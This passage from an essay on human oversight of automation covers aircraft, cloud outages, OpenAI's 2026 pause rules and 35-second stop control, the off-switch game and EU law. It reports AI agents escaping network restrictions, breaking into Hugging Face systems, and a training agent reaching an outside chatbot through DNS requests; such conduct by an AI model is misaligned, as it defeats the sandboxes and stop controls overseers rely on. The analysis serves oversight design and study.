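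European nuclear regulators expect designers to assume no help from operators for about 30 minutes, whereas Boeing's assessment relied on pilots responding within seconds. Pilots don't have half an hour to respond, so the automation has to handle a bad sensor reading. Shepardson (2019) reported that Boeing was revising MCAS to use both sensors.

The failure on these flights looked like several unrelated problems, so "Don't intervene unless the automation fails" would have been poor advice. The pilots needed a recognisable sign, such as the stabiliser repeatedly moving the wrong way, and a way to stop the movement before the aircraft became hard to fly by hand.

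### Automation that could not repair itself

Amazon's outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, when customers lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that maintains the database's entries in DNS, the internet's address book. One program writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of another program apply them.

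Each copy checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, but only once, before it starts. That night one copy ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it wrote an entry, and it replaced a new plan with a much older one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the older plan. This removed every address for the database in Amazon's Northern Virginia region and left the system unable to apply any more plans.

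Engineers had to repair it by hand. They found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. They also had to repair some of the internal tools they needed for the recovery.

Other systems failed in turn. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers tried to reconnect to so many of them that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several remedies, then cleared the queue by limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines.

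Later, automatic health checks began to fail on healthy equipment because new servers were entering service before their network settings had arrived. The automation then took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. and switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the servers had recovered.

Amazon still needs to automate the address system because it maintains hundreds of thousands of these entries. But running three copies of a program did not protect against a fault in how the copies interacted, and repair ultimately depended on a person. That person needs emergency access, such as a break-glass route, and tools that still work when the service is down. AWS also disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw, which follows the usual advice to repair the system as well as its output.

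### When stopping is easier to justify than taking over

Suppose an operator thinks there is a chance p that the automation has failed, and that a failure left alone does harm H. Stopping costs S whether or not anything is wrong. An operator who takes over has a chance r of failing too, with the same harm. Then

stopping beats carrying on if p > S/H

taking over beats carrying on if p > r

If H is 100, S is 5 and r is 30%, the operator should be willing to stop the system when the chance of failure reaches 5%, but to take over only when it reaches 30%. Years without practice raise r but needn't raise S.

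The comparison changes when no safe state exists. For an aircraft in flight, stopping everything would do about as much harm as the failure. The 737 MAX crews could halt only one function, and then had to do its job themselves. When other people depend on a system, S includes their losses. If S is 60 in the example, the operator should stop the system only when the chance of failure reaches 60%. Engineers can reduce S by letting operators stop one part at a time. Amazon's engineers did this with the automatic response to health checks, but during the four and a half hours it was off, it would not have removed equipment that had really failed.

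The same consequences determine what an operator should do when in doubt. Reactor operators have to leave emergency cooling running, because stopping it could destroy the core. A company that trains AI models can pause a run and lose mostly time, since it can resume from a checkpoint.

### OpenAI's pauses and its stop control

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the restrictions that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then let jobs resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept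 its largest planned run on hold.

OpenAI decided on these pauses after the event, but it also wrote a rule for future events. Its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They therefore don't need to prove that something is wrong, or even understand it, before pausing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the model output it covers.

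A real case soon tested these arrangements. On 20 September, an agent in training had to find obscure information without using the internet. When its searches failed, it began probing the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot through DNS requests, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The agent first asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 more requests for help with its task.

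The monitor raised an alert, but the automatic stop did not work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. The August rule allowed half an hour. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had made further attempts to break the system. Training resumed on 1 October.

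In November, OpenAI announced a central stop control called Control Room. Each research job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks that the job still has permission before producing any output. A person or a monitoring system can stop a job by withdrawing its permission. Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that output then ends within 35 seconds. There is a delay because the software briefly stores recent permissions to avoid checking every one afresh.

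OpenAI put the control there because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs, so a stop built into that code would be unreliable. After a stop, the job's own program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that model output also stops if the control itself goes down. That default is sensible for research, but it would be much more disruptive in a service that hospitals or banks relied on.

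CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start with the order to stop, and that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the control or how many stops were false alarms. Deciding to stop is still the slow part. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 7 more actions in 35 seconds, but 1,800 in the two and a half hours that staff needed in September.

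Anthropic argued in August that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that would call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Good guardrails make a halt less likely. But OpenAI had also assumed, in its safety case for the September run, that the model could not reach the internet. A planned halt is for cases where such an assumption turns out to be false.

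### The off-switch game

A stop control is less reliable if the system has a reason to get around it. Safe interruptibility deals with reasons that a machine might learn from past interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, examines when a machine that reasons about its choices would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

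In the game, the machine is designed only to benefit a person, but it is uncertain what would benefit them. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait, so the person can stop it.

Suppose an AI agent is considering deleting a folder of old files. It puts the chance that the person wants them gone at 70%, in which case deleting them is worth 10. Otherwise deleting them costs 15. The expected values are

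acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

switching off: 0

waiting, if the person never errs: 0.7 × 10 = 7

Waiting is worth 4.5 more than acting, because the person blocks the deletion exactly when it would do harm. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whichever choice is right, the value of waiting falls to

0.7 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 15 × ε = 7 − 11.5ε

The table shows how much the agent gains by waiting instead of acting at once, including for an agent that is 95% sure.

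| How often the person errs | Gain if the agent is 70% sure | Gain if the agent is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.50 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 3.35 | −0.28 |
| 20% | 2.20 | −1.30 |
| 40% | −0.10 | −3.35 |

The agent that is 70% sure should wait for anyone who errs less than about 39% of the time. If it is 95% sure, that limit drops to about 7%. As with the earlier condition for useful overrides, the person's judgement has to be better when the system makes better decisions.

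One objection is that this protection depends on the machine doubting its goal when it should. A machine given the wrong goal may be 95% sure that the goal is right, and it would then ignore a person who should stop it. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that errors in how designers specify the machine's beliefs about its goal can remove its reason to obey. Even a well-designed machine will have less reason to wait for a person as it learns more about what people want.

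The game also assumes that the person knows enough to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber and colleagues (2024), drops that assumption and finds that a machine with private information may do better by not waiting for the person's decision, even if the person is perfectly rational. Developers also don't build today's AI agents to explicitly calculate a person's benefit, so these agents may not have the incentive the game describes. These are good reasons to put the stop outside the model, where it works regardless of the model's goals.

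### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of some products. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

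- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

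Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

Like the US aviation standard, the article covers what a person must be able to do, but not when to do it. An organisation can meet it and still tell staff to override the system only under named conditions, as long as they can actually override and stop it.

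### Green's critique and automation bias

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that duties like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect. The duty then makes a poor system look acceptable, because an agency can buy a flawed algorithm and point to the official overseeing it as a safeguard. When the algorithm does harm, the official takes the blame, although the agency and the vendor made the important choices.

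Much of the case for a person stepping in rests on automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, when they follow its wrong output. Britain's Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over substantial contrary evidence, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches.

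Experience and warnings offer limited protection. After testing Tesla's Autopilot system in 2016, a president of the company wrote that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add stronger alerts, and four months later the regulators opened an investigation into whether the change had worked.

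Cases like these show how oversight fails but not how often, because nobody investigates the drives on which someone caught the mistake. Experiments give a better idea of how often it fails. In Anthropic's study of a coding agent, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, though none of their own work was at risk.

Defenders of oversight have several replies. Much of the evidence concerns people who check decisions one by one, the task most likely to wear down their attention. Article 14 also requires a way to stop the whole system, and an official who misses most individual errors may still notice that complaints have tripled. Some people do improve on automation, as the car-parts buyers did with new products. Removing people also risks leaving faults that only they could have corrected. Kahn and colleagues accept that a human in the loop can't prevent every accident, but think well-adjusted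 technical and human safeguards together offer the best chance of reducing the risk. They also describe how a bias against automation caused harm in the US Navy's use of its Aegis combat system.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. He doesn't propose abolishing oversight, which is what these replies argue against. His proposal seems right, and organisations can often get the evidence by the methods described earlier, such as ignoring a random share of overrides or staging test faults. Article 14's requirement that people stay aware of automation bias is the weakest item on its list, because knowing about the risks did not seem to make the programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey more careful.

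### Written conditions

A useful instruction tells operators which sign to look for, what to do, and when to hand control back. The table lists three such instructions.

| Rule | Condition | Action | When to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor emergency cooling, 1979 | 20 minutes of cooling, and water at least 50°F below boiling | Operators may stop the pumps | When the margin falls below 50°F |
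| 737 MAX stabiliser, 2018 | Repeated nose-down movement and growing force on the controls | Cut off the motor and trim by hand | Not during that flight |
| OpenAI training, 2026 | 30 minutes without proof that a top-priority alert is false | Pause the activity | For the September pause, once OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and tested the system further |

Handing control back to the automated system is easy to neglect. The Lion Air captain who landed safely had reconnected the motor once to see what would happen, and the fault returned. That test might have been dangerous closer to the ground. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring companies to have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The decision to resume would then follow a procedure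 as well.

Some steps should always require a person. As Hale argued in *Risky Business Requires Active Operators* (2017), automation that removes human error also removes human error correction. He recommends keeping operators active where a change could do serious damage and no program can check that it is right, such as a new software release. For example, he warns against releases that also restructure the database automatically. If the site then slows down, engineers will look for a bug in the new version before they think of the database.

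Hale's company sold a tool that required someone to press a button before each release, and he gives no measurements of its effect. People who had to press a button fifty times a day would soon do it without checking, so the approach suits only a few risky steps.

### Drills

Operators lose skills they don't use, and emergencies are too rare to keep them in practice. Drills need to reproduce what makes an emergency hard. In Boeing's test, pilots faced a moving stabiliser without the other warnings, so the test revealed little about how a crew would respond to all of them at once. The NTSB cites research that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments consider every alert a fault could set off, and that aircraft systems help pilots see which action to take first.

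Drills should also cover what operators do after they stop the automation. A crew that practises only using the cutout switches has not practised flying a badly trimmed aircraft by hand. Similarly, an engineer who knows how to stop a program may never have restarted everything that depends on it. AWS had no procedure for recovering its server-management system when its outage occurred, and afterwards it began building tests of that recovery.

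The stop control needs its own drills, because a control that people rarely use can fail unnoticed. If a control works in all n tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 successful tests, that upper limit is one failure in ten, and lowering it to one in a hundred takes 300 successful tests. Software can run 300 tests overnight on a copy of the system. Tests that involve people will be far fewer, so they should focus on the decision to stop, which took up most of the delay in OpenAI's September incident.

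### Reviewing each intervention

After every intervention, someone should establish what the operator saw, whether a written condition for intervening was met, what the automation would have done otherwise, and what needs repair. Reviewers should judge the decision by what the operator could have known at the time. They should also examine alerts that nobody acted on. If only people who step in have to explain themselves, the review gives operators another reason not to intervene, and they will start to ignore what they know.

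A successful intervention needs a review as much as a failed one, because the fault is usually still there. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew used the cutout switches to stop repeated nose-down movements. The captain then told an engineer about the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but the NTSB's account of his report does not include the movements or the switches. On the next flight, with a different crew, the left angle-of-attack sensor still read about 20 degrees higher than the right.
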